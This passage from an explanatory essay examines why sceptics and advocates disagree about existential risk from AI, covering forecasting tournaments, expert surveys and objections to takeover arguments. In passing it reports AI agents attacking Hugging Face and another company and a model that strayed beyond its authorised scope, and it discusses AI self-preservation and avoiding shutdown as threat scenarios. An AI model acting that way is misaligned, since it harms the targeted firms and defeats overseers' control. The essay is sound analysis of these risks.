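Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, saying that each estimate already assumed the earlier ways of avoiding catastrophe had failed. Harms doubts that this assumption was applied fully, and thinks the blogger counted one reason for optimism twice. By the third row, ordinary training has failed, but the blogger's reasons for optimism at that point include steering the systems' drives with reinforcement learning, which is much of what ordinary training does.

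Suppose making AI safe is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that ordinary training and better methods each work 95% of the time if it is easy and 45% of the time if it is hard. Each then works 70% of the time on average. But if ordinary training has failed, the problem is probably hard, and better methods have only a 49% chance of working. Using 49% in the third row raises the final figure from 2.6% to 4.4%.

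Harms also objects that the table leaves out some routes to disaster, such as misuse, which Bentham's Bulldog estimated separately at 8%. He dislikes the blogger's suggestion of taking "the outside view on each step", too. Somebody estimating humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years could decide that 99% feels about right for any single year, such as 2093, and end up with a 63% chance of doom over the century.

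The reply shows how tempting the method is. To argue that 60% is too high for the fourth row, Harms lists five things that must all happen: the AI has to be scary, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. He repeats the blogger's remark that five steps at 80% each come to about one in three. Dividing an outcome into necessary steps tends to make it look less likely, whether the outcome is good or bad. Listing alternative routes to an outcome tends to make it look more likely. For example, twenty independent routes to disaster at 5% each give a 64% chance of at least one disaster.

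Harms would rather ask only two questions: whether anyone will build superintelligence, and whether things will be fine if they do. The blogger's figures imply about a 97% chance that things will be fine. Harms thinks anyone that optimistic is overconfident or uninformed, though a commenter pointed out that the blogger's estimate isn't far from the median in a large survey of AI researchers. Asking only two questions leaves less room for hidden arithmetic mistakes, but it makes it harder to see why two people disagree. A reader could estimate the risk both ways and look for the reason if the results differ.

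Vague terms can invalidate the probability calculated from an argument's steps. "Goal-directed", for example, can describe an agent that pursues a high score in a test without permission or, in a much stronger sense, a system that would spend years working towards control of the world. A reader could give the first step 80% with the weak sense in mind and the third step 40% with the strong sense in mind. The product would be meaningless because the two steps describe different kinds of system. This error is easy to miss because every step looks reasonable on its own. Before multiplying, the reader should write down what each term means and check that she would give the same probabilities with that meaning throughout.

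### Limiting what one argument can do

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, recommends cluster thinking as a different defence against hidden errors. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) contrasts it with sequence thinking, which means making a decision from a single model by estimating each step and accepting the result. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several angles, such as a detailed model, expert opinion and the record of similar plans, and limits how much each can affect the decision according to how robust it is, meaning roughly how well it would hold up after more information and thought.

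Karnofsky argues that one missing or badly estimated step can ruin an argument with many steps. Robin Hanson defended signing up for cryonics with ten propositions, each 50–80% likely. If the true probability of one of them is one in 100,000, the calculation is useless. Karnofsky also imagines a drunk person who has found a clever argument for jumping from a height. She would be wise to put a firm limit on what any argument can persuade her to do, because she would have to correct her mistakes with the same impaired judgement.

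Karnofsky's reason for consulting experts fits the formula well. He says their opinion often predicts "which way the arguments I haven't thought of yet will point", so it is a natural guide to the second figure.

The formula also limits how much a single model can add to the total risk. If Yudkowsky's model has a 20% chance of being right, it can't add more than 20 points, so raising the risk it implies from 99% to 99.9999% barely changes the total. Evidence that the model is right can raise the limit. Suppose the model makes ten independent predictions, each twice as likely to come true if the model is right as if it is wrong, and all ten come true. The odds that the model is right then rise from 1:4 to 256:1.

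A sceptic who kept the limit at 20% after that would block a large change of mind that the evidence justified. This is the main danger of cluster thinking. Karnofsky doesn't recommend a fixed limit, and he says that people who have investigated a chain of reasoning thoroughly may rely on it much more. He also admits that he resisted several ideas he later considered extremely important, including some people's views about which global catastrophes are most worrying. He had taken them for naive chains of logic and underestimated how much work had gone into them.

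The method gives no formula for robustness, and Karnofsky concedes that cluster thinkers often can't explain how they weigh things. So a sceptic can say she sees nothing wrong with the case for AI risk but gives it little weight, and never say what would change that. Karnofsky says an advocate should try to reduce the uncertainty in the argument, not merely show that nobody has found a flaw. To be open to this, the sceptic has to say which part is uncertain. For example, she might say she would give the argument more weight if independent researchers could reliably predict what goals a training method produces.

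Karnofsky defends cluster thinking as a way to make better decisions, and says people can use it without forming a definite belief about how likely anything is. He thinks sequence thinking is better for discussion and for understanding a subject deeply, and that the world needs more of it. Cluster thinking limits the weight of any single argument, which is most useful when a tiny probability of an enormous loss would otherwise dominate every other consideration. The limit matters less when the probability is 21%, or even 2.6%, a figure that alarmed Bentham's Bulldog enough to encourage readers to look for jobs in AI safety.

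## What happens when sceptics read the arguments

If technical arguments replace heuristics in practice, sceptics who read the arguments should change their estimates of the risk. Studies of machine-learning experts, forecasters and members of the public have mostly found small changes. A sceptic whose estimate stays the same may still have engaged with the arguments, provided she can restate them and name the step she rejects.

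### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured how well AI experts know the case for existential risk from AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds of the participants were academics, a sixth worked in industry and just under a tenth were safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a fellowship programme in Cambridge.

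Participants rated how well they knew four machine learning terms and four AI safety terms. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Grace's second step depends on this idea. Field reports that 63% of participants had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all. The true share is at least 37%, because that many knew at least a little about it.

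People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". The correlation was −0.23, which means that familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Some differences look larger. Among participants familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems that become more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises.

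A correlation can't establish that. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and they pick up the vocabulary as they read. Someone who likes thought experiments might also be more likely to read safety papers and to take them seriously. Safety researchers further complicate the correlation, because they know the terms from their work. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.6, compared with 3.3 for academics. If their familiarity with instrumental convergence was 2.5 points higher than everyone else's, which is a guess, this small group could produce a correlation of roughly −0.2 even if knowing the term made no difference to anyone else.

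Field also found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning. If we infer that ignorance of safety research causes scepticism, we should also infer that ignorance of machine learning causes alarm.

The survey also makes it hard to say who the sceptics are. 43% of participants thought catastrophic risks were overstated, but 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

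### An experiment with short texts

An experiment avoids the problem of who chooses to read, and Field ran a small one. Survey software randomly gave each participant one of four texts:

- an excerpt on alignment by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about other technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
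- a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which served as the control because it doesn't mention existential risk

Participants rated nine statements about AI before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and they responded similarly to very different texts.

The experiment is weak evidence that arguments don't persuade people. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so it could easily have missed a shift of half a point on the five-point scale. The reading also took less than five minutes, hardly enough time to follow an argument, let alone restate it. Some of the readers' comments resembled Krueger's heuristics. One complained that there was no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to extrapolating from a graph.

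### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects that required much more of participants. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters, including nuclear war, pandemics and an AI catastrophe. They worked alone at first, then in teams of specialists or superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read what other teams had written. They could win money for persuading others. Scott Alexander explained in *The Extinction Tournament* that the two groups were supposed to converge on good predictions by combining the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill.

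The AI specialists and superforecasters did not converge. At the end, the median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reported that few participants had changed their minds, even among the most active.

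In comments on the announcement, several participants blamed the format. One couldn't remember ever having a comment-thread conversation that changed anyone's beliefs, and had wanted to set up calls instead. Another often waited more than a week for feedback, had forgotten the details by then, and never felt connected to a team of "mostly anonymous usernames". A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. According to another commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

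Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation. They argue that the lack of movement would be puzzling in ideal Bayesian reasoners, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody can later embarrass them with the outcome. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. The overestimate counts against those people's judgement. The difference between near and distant forecasts is weaker evidence, because someone who honestly thinks the danger will come from systems nobody has built yet would show the same pattern.

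### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again, with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were specialists found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The institute published the results in March 2024, and a journal version by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

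| Median | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

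The concerned group's estimates moved further in percentage points, but not necessarily because of the sceptics. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of the six said they did so because AI risk began to get attention from politicians and the public after GPT-4 was released.

Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so the sceptics had engaged with the case for concern. The sceptics expected AI to take much longer to far surpass humans in every relevant domain, thought that few AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, doubted that even an advanced AI could easily kill everyone, and trusted society more to respond to the danger. These are objections to particular premises, which the commenter on King's post had asked sceptics to provide.

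The last row of the table suggests that the two groups were closer than their estimates for 2100 imply. It covers human extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The study's definition of an existential catastrophe was much narrower, covering only human extinction or a collapse of the population or economy lasting at least a million years. A world in which AI ruled over a large and prosperous human population would not count. Some sceptics also objected to being called unconcerned, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

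The researchers asked both groups to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates the most. Most of the questions they considered will have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even answering that question would be expected to narrow the 22.7 percentage point gap between the groups' estimates by only about 1.2 points.

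The institute's illustration of a fairly informative question helps to explain why the figure is so low. A sceptic puts the risk at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance of some alarming event by 2030. If it happens, she will more than triple her estimate, to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 0.41%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two figures average to her original 1%. She can't expect in advance to become more worried, because that expectation would already be a reason to worry more.

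The sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said they would respond to real-world demonstrations. It would be worth asking the same 11 people for new estimates after the incidents of July 2026, because those incidents are closer to what they had in mind than anything that had happened by 2023.

### Whose forecasts did better

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers 38 of the 172 questions and shows that both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely and specialists 8.6%.

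These results favour the specialists on how fast AI would improve, one of the disputed premises, but they don't extend to the rest of the case. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Participants' accuracy also had almost no correlation with how much existential risk they expected, so readers can't yet settle the dispute by trusting the better forecasters.

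The disagreement over risk doesn't seem to come mainly from different views on when AGI will arrive. On the institute's 2026 panel, the experts' and superforecasters' median dates for AGI were three years apart. The collaboration's two groups were also close on whether powerful AI would arrive by 2100, but differed by four centuries on when it would displace humans.

### Why so few people moved

Different priors are the simplest explanation. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% can find an argument fairly strong and still end up well below 1%, which looks like stubbornness to somebody who started at 25%. If this explanation is right, a new argument should change people's odds by similar factors, and hearing it again should have little effect.

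The collaboration only partly fits this explanation. The median sceptic's odds rose by a fifth while the median concerned participant's odds fell by a quarter, so the two groups weren't simply applying the same likelihood ratio to different priors. But most participants had probably seen the main arguments before the project began, which would explain why both changes were small.

A talk at Harvard in March 2026 is a better test, because the audience included newcomers. Nate Soares argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI would kill everyone. He then discussed the argument for 35 minutes with a moderator who raised counterarguments, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares 89 people's estimates of the risk before and after the event.

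| How much they knew already | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates and people already familiar with the arguments mostly didn't, as the explanation predicts. The evidence has obvious weaknesses. Soares was both the speaker and one of the paper's two authors, there was no control group, and only two of the ten experts changed their estimates. Some people may also have felt obliged to give a higher estimate after an hour of warnings, although the survey was anonymous.

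A less noticeable result is more awkward for advocates. Before the talk, people who knew a lot about the arguments were no more worried than people who knew little, though they should have been if scepticism came from ignorance. After it, people who had known less tended to give higher estimates than those who had known more. Perhaps newcomers overreact to a first hearing and settle down later, as participants did in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments. The survey didn't follow anyone up, so it is unknown whether the newcomers' estimates later fell.

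Another explanation is that people interpret every argument through a worldview. Field found two clusters of belief among the experts. Some see AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and can be switched off, while others see it as an uncontrollable agent that will try to preserve itself. In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel compares the two outlooks to the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. Samuel, who trained in philosophy, can usually compare an argument with its counterargument but found it hard to take both outlooks seriously at the same time. Samuel describes a worldview as a set of values, assumptions, and ways of interpreting evidence and making predictions, which support one another and can hide a faulty part.

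If this is right, a single argument should rarely change anyone's mind, and people's views on separate questions should be correlated. The tournament provides some support, because participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. A general sense of how fragile the world is could explain that pattern, while arguments about machine goals can't.

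Field's clusters are weaker support than they seem, because consistent reasoning from one premise would produce the same pattern. Someone who thinks AI systems will have no goals of their own should also think people can switch them off, since a system without goals has no reason to resist. Worldviews may also be open to argument. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on how guests of the Lex Fridman podcast discuss AI risk, divides their disagreements into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Two people who divide their own dispute this way may find that much of what felt like a clash of worldviews is a disagreement about a few causal claims, which they can examine separately.

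Distrust of persuasion could also keep people from changing their minds. A sceptic who has learned not to trust clever arguments should be less swayed when she knows that somebody is trying to persuade her. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested this with people who believed conspiracy theories and talked to an AI system. When the researchers told participants that the AI would try to persuade them, belief still fell by about 9 points, which was not detectably different from the effect of the standard version. An AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments reduced belief much less.

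The comparison with AI risk is loose. Conspiracy believers are usually wrong about something that has already happened, and the AI can supply facts about it. The case for AI existential risk depends on forecasts, for which there are fewer facts. People may also distrust a human campaigner with a stake in the outcome more than they distrust a machine. Still, the experiment makes it harder to argue that people never change their minds, or that they stop listening once they know somebody wants to convince them.

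Sceptics say they remain unconvinced because the arguments are weak. If so, well-informed sceptics should stay sceptical and be able to say what is wrong with the arguments, as the 11 sceptics did. Good rebuttals should also lower the concerned group's estimates, but the evidence fits this prediction less well. After eight weeks with opponents who understood their case, the median concerned participant still put the risk at 20%. A sceptic can answer that these people had built careers on the danger and were reluctant to give up their belief in it. But that is a heuristic about motives, and the concerned group could say something similar about superforecasters who made their reputations by predicting that the world changes slowly.

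Opponents who work together on other subjects also often change their views little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify either way.

Priors and worldviews together probably best explain what happened over the eight weeks. According to the institute, the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones. Both are heuristics drawn from similar past cases, so the arguments didn't make them redundant, and each group still relied on its own after dozens of hours of reading and debate. The groups also disagreed about how much to trust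 arguments with many steps. Reading another such argument won't settle that disagreement, because it is about model error.

### People who did change their minds

Some sceptics have changed their views considerably. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organisation was then called, and argued against donating to it. One of his main objections was that developers could build advanced AI as a tool that gives people information rather than an agent that acts on its own. In 2016 he wrote that he had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk, and Open Philanthropy, which he led, made it a major priority.

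Reading the arguments can't have been enough to convince him, since by 2012 he had read them closely and named the step he rejected. Over the next four years he spent much more time on the subject, and AI improved a great deal. His case suggests that engaging with the arguments can have a delayed effect. A sceptic who has identified the premise she doubts knows which developments should change her mind, while someone who dismissed the whole idea as ridiculous would have less reason to notice them.

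Yudkowsky changed his own mind earlier. According to Samuel, Yudkowsky first wanted to speed up the creation of superintelligent AI, then became alarmed after studying how hard it would be to give such a system the right goals. He had always believed the technology would be powerful, so he had to change his mind about only part of the case for AI risk.

The Effective Altruism Forum writer who replaced "self-driving" with "pre-driven" moved in the opposite direction, blaming an earlier belief in AI risk on misleading language and two other biases. The writer, a mathematician and computer scientist, already had enjoyable, well-paid and respected work that lacked only "cosmic significance", which a chance to save the world would provide. The writer also thought that people overestimate tiny risks because they usually express probabilities as percentages and feel silly writing a long row of zeros.

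Some evidence supports the point about percentages. A commenter on the tournament's results noted that members of the public gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that specialists and superforecasters were probably less affected, but nobody had tested this.

The writer changed their mind by applying heuristics about motives to their own beliefs, without any new argument about AI. That is a fair reason to return to an earlier estimate, but not to go far below it. The writer nevertheless suggested that the chance of AI safety work being effective might be less than 10⁻⁵⁰, while describing the draft that defended this number as very rough. Several readers asked to see the arguments about AI itself.

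## When to start reading and when to stop relying on heuristics

The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project spent 80 hours on AI risk. Few people will ever spend that long on it, and there are too many other alarming claims for anyone to study them all. Krueger argued in *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* that people therefore have to ration their attention, and that an idea should clear a "somewhat high bar" before it gets any.

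### What a filter saves and what it misses

Suppose 1,000 alarming claims are in circulation and two of them are real. Each takes 20 hours to study, so studying them all would take about ten years of full-time work. A reader instead filters them with first-pass heuristics, which pass 1% of the false claims and half of the real ones.

| | False claims | Real claims | Hours to study them |
|---|---|---|---|
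| All claims | 998 | 2 | 20,000 |
| Claims that pass the filter | 10 | 1 | 220 |
| Claims that fail it | 988 | 1 | 19,780 |

The filter saves her nearly 20,000 hours, and each claim she studies has a 1 in 11 chance of being real instead of 1 in 500. But she misses one of the two real dangers. She would have to study about 500 rejected claims on average to find it, so she is right not to try.

But the rejection is weaker evidence than she may think. A claim has a 0.2% chance of being real before she applies the filter and about a 0.1% chance after it fails, so nearly all her confidence that the claim is false comes from the base rate.

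These pass rates are invented, and the real ones are unknown. In his post on the "ridiculous" argument, King proposed using historical examples to check how well such gut reactions had done. He expected that they had done pretty well, but that the exceptions would persuade many people to look more deeply into AI risk.

### Why a filter that always says no looks so good

The reader's filter classifies 989 of the 1,000 claims correctly, rejecting 988 false ones and passing one real one. A filter that rejects every claim classifies 998 correctly, but it will never find a danger.

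In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes people who use the second kind of filter. One is a security guard at a pillow shop who hears noises at night. They keep turning out to be the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but his employer could replace him with a rock that has "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it.

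In another of Alexander's stories, a queen rules an island with a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year. Her honest advisers sometimes raise a false alarm or admit they aren't sure. Others secretly consult a rock and always tell her the volcano is not erupting. She and her successors punish the false alarms and promote the confident advisers. After 500 years only the confident ones are left, and everybody dies when the volcano erupts.

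Such a volcano has a 61% chance of staying quiet for 500 years, so advisers who know nothing will usually have a perfect record for that long. Their "no" has a likelihood ratio of 1, because they are as likely to say it just before an eruption as in any other year. Alexander mainly worries that listeners will treat it as evidence anyway. For example, someone who is 99.9% sure that a danger isn't real may become 99.999% sure after hearing several experts agree. If the experts were only using the heuristic she already had, she has lowered her odds that the danger is real a hundredfold without any new evidence.

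Before counting an expert's dismissal of AI risk as evidence, a listener should ask whether the expert would have said the same if the danger were real. It helps to know whether he has ever taken an alarm seriously. The dismissal is more informative from an expert who worried early about a new virus, and was right, than from one who has dismissed warnings about every new technology and disease. Like the queen's advisers, somebody who predicts a catastrophe every year gives the same answer whether or not the danger is real.

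Alexander recommends the rock to anyone who is often tempted by strange ideas. He objects only to experts who repeat what is written on it and pass this off as their own analysis.

### What lowers the bar for reading

Whether a reader should spend 20 hours studying a claim depends on how much discovering a real danger would be worth to her. If it would be worth 1,000 hours, she should study any claim with more than a 2% chance of being real. On the earlier figures, she should study the claims that pass her filter and skip the rest.

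Higher stakes lower this bar. If the discovery were worth 40,000 hours, the bar would be 0.05%, and she should study even the claims that fail the filter. This is a problem because anyone can raise the stakes by describing a bigger disaster. Krueger mentions Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades someone to hand over his money by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the price.

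The best way to decide whether to read the detailed arguments is to consider what the reader would do differently if she knew the answer, rather than how large the disaster would be. A retired teacher who becomes convinced of AI risk can do little about it. A legislator about to vote on AI rules or a student choosing a research career can do much more. Machine learning researchers also have an unusual amount to decide, since they build the systems. Krueger thought they should not refuse to consider the case when somebody they respect or know personally presents it well. He was less sure they had that obligation if they had only seen a few headlines about Elon Musk.

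When a first read takes little time, it also makes sense to read about less promising claims. Suppose a half-hour summary lets the reader discard nine out of ten false claims without losing any real ones. She can then use a looser filter that passes both real claims and 5% of the false ones. She reads 52 summaries in 26 hours and studies the seven remaining claims in 140 hours. The total is 166 hours, less than the 220 she spent before, and she no longer misses any real claims.

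The case for AI risk is cheap to sample. Veedrac, in *Veedrac's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, fits it into one sentence with five claims:

- Future systems may plausibly have superhuman abilities.
- Capable systems necessarily have instrumental goals, meaning goals they pursue as a means to something else.
- Different systems' instrumental goals tend to converge.
- Heavy selection for other goals is unlikely to preserve human preferences unless somebody preserves them on purpose.
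- Nobody knows how to make an AI system reliably encode any complex preference.

A reader can go through this in a minute and notice which claim she doubts most. If she wants more detail, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* has a main part of about 5,700 words and requires reading a paper of similar length. Most people could read both in about an hour, though checking them would take much longer. Someone who has already spent an evening arguing about whether the subject deserves attention can hardly claim to lack the time. A commenter on King's post said that people in a long debate should spend at least some of that time on the details.

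When a relevant fact changes, the bar stays the same, but a claim the reader rejected earlier may now clear it. Suppose she learns something that is 20 times as common when an alarm is real as when it is false, like the specialists' agreement in the earlier example about past alarms. A claim that had a 0.1% chance of being real now has about a 2% chance, which is just enough to clear the bar. If the fact was part of her filter, she can apply the filter again. A researcher who dismissed AI risk in 2019 because only outsiders worried about it and his own systems were stupid has since lost both reasons, so he needs to look at the question again, though he may still be right.

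### The test of engagement

A reader can test whether she has engaged with the case for AI risk by restating it to an advocate. If the advocate accepts her version, she only has to name the step she rejects, if any, and she can pass the test while remaining a sceptic.

The restatement matters because people often refute a case that nobody makes. One commenter on Grace's essay argued that AI can't be a threat because a computer never gets angry, greedy or hungry for power. An advocate wouldn't accept this as a restatement of their case, since none of Grace's three steps mentions feelings. The same commenter wrote that an AI can only give bad advice, which people can ignore unless they are foolish enough to hand over control. This objection does address the third step, and an advocate can answer it by pointing to systems that already act without waiting for approval.

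People can also discuss the arguments at length without naming a step they dispute. The commenter on King's post whose friends cited failed predictions of doom also described longer conversations about specific ideas. The friends accept that AI may be dangerous, perhaps even that it will cause suffering somewhere, but feel that it will never affect them personally. They may be right, but an advocate who wanted to change their minds wouldn't know which step to argue for.

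*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* is useful to someone looking for her own objection. It sorts the counterarguments into five main groups: superintelligent AI will not arrive, it couldn't take over, it wouldn't want to, people will solve the problem in time, or a takeover would be good. It also cites a British opinion poll in which people who put the risk below 1% gave their reasons. About a third thought AI wouldn't be able to defeat humanity, and about a third thought it wouldn't want to. The most common reason, given by 61%, was that something else would destroy civilisation first, which is a real objection to a premise.

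### Sceptics who name the step they reject

Grace, who thinks the risk is a reasonable concern, objects to all three steps of the argument she set out. She challenges the first by distinguishing two meanings of "goal-directed". A utility maximiser always does whatever best serves one consistent set of preferences, so it has a reason to seek control of everything. A weaker kind of goal-directed system pushes towards a goal only in familiar circumstances. For example, a machine that follows an enormous list of if-then rules could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to tidy it. Grace argues that businesses may prefer the weaker kind, just as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

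Grace objects to the second step because an AI system's values may end up close enough to human ones. Some advocates warn that leaving out a single human value, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace compares this to a child who draws a face from memory and forgets the nose. Systems that learn from photographs of faces almost never forget the nose, and a system that learns values from examples may be equally unlikely to leave out the dislike of boredom. A commenter replied that people can check a face by looking at it, but values are harder to test, and behaviour is a poor guide to them because people make mistakes. The reply is strong, but it concerns how well people can check the result, and Grace could still be right about what the system learns.

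Against the third step, Grace argues that humans owe their power mostly to society, not to individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to get a pot of water. The Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician. So we shouldn't expect an AI system somewhat cleverer than any person to outdo a whole society. This argument works best against scenarios involving a single brilliant AI system. But Grace also guesses that AI systems will be better than humans at absorbing information and coordinating, and the attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents.

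For each objection, Grace described what the world might look like if she were right. A reader can now compare some of these descriptions with what happened.

| Grace's objection | What one might see if it is right | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People may mostly want AI that isn't an agent | Most demand is for systems that transform an input, such as image generators | Weakened: companies run huge numbers of agents |
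| Systems may lack the drive to control everything | They make plans for their users but rarely do anything shocking | Mixed: most use is uneventful, but agents attacked a real company |
| People may not trust AI with important work | Where trust matters, less goal-directed systems and people often get the job | Some support: OpenAI shelved a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
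| AI may speed up AI research only moderately | Progress quickens as it has with other technologies, without a leap to superintelligence in minutes | Mixed: no such leap, but METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed |

Grace also applies the whole argument to corporations. They pursue goals, their goals differ from humanity's, and they can do far more than any individual, yet few people expect them to wipe us out. An advocate can answer that corporations consist of humans, or that they aren't clever or coherent enough. Grace accepts that these may be good answers, but then the argument has to include them as premises, where sceptics can examine them.

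The four survival stories described by Cappelen and colleagues, who aren't sceptics, show how much a sceptic has to claim. AI destroys humanity only if all four stories fail. If each has a 50% chance of coming true, given that the earlier ones failed, the risk is 6.25%. At 90% each the risk is 0.01%, and at 10% each it is about 66%. To get the risk below 1%, a sceptic has to give each story about a 68% chance, or be much more confident in one of them. For instance, she could be 99% sure that scientific barriers will stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, and ignore the other three stories.

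The paper raises difficulties for every story. One hope is that an accident will frighten humanity into a ban, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and have not been banned. Another is that people will always detect and disable dangerous systems. Cappelen and colleagues reply that small risks add up over thousands of years. A 0.1% annual chance of failure becomes 63% over a millennium but only about 10% over a century, so a sceptic asking about this century can accept their reasoning and be much less worried by it.

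Some popular objections don't concern any premise of the case for existential risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out three arguments from the media as numbered premises and evaluates them. The first premise of one, the Distraction Argument, is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to the future. The next is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.

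Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for the claim about investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and faster development then made people worry. More investment could also pay for work on present harms.

Even if the Distraction Argument is sound, its conclusion is about attention and has no bearing on how likely extinction is. An editor could reasonably cite it as a reason to run fewer stories about extinction. Melanie Mitchell, a Santa Fe Institute professor whom the paper quotes, made a similar point about distraction in a 2024 interview. She also said she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. There she rejects a premise, Grace's second step, so an advocate can ask for her reasons.

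### When a reader finds no flaw

The commenter who accepted heuristics only as a first-pass judgement demanded that readers who find no real disagreement "update a bunch" towards the advocates.

The demand is fair to someone who called the idea ridiculous. Ridiculous ideas have obvious flaws, so she in effect predicted that she would find one. If she reads carefully and doesn't, she should change her estimate a lot. The demand is less fair to someone who expected a clever case with a hidden mistake. A clever case won't surprise her, and she should also allow for being easy to persuade and for errors that nobody has noticed. But she should state this expectation before she reads, because afterwards it would be too convenient an excuse.

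A reader can also find nothing wrong with the reasoning and still doubt the premises. If she gives each of Grace's three steps a 30% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, her probability for all three is 2.7%. This should satisfy the commenter, since giving a premise a low probability is a way of disagreeing with an assumption, though an advocate can still ask why she chose 30%.

"May be right" doesn't require a high estimate either. Someone who goes from 0.5% to 5% still thinks the advocates are probably wrong, but her estimate is ten times higher. The demand also applies to advocates. Someone who is 99% sure of doom, reads Grace's objections and can't answer them should become noticeably less sure.

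### What each side owes the other

Another commenter on King's post thought that one side has a duty to engage with the actual arguments, and the other has a duty to provide them.

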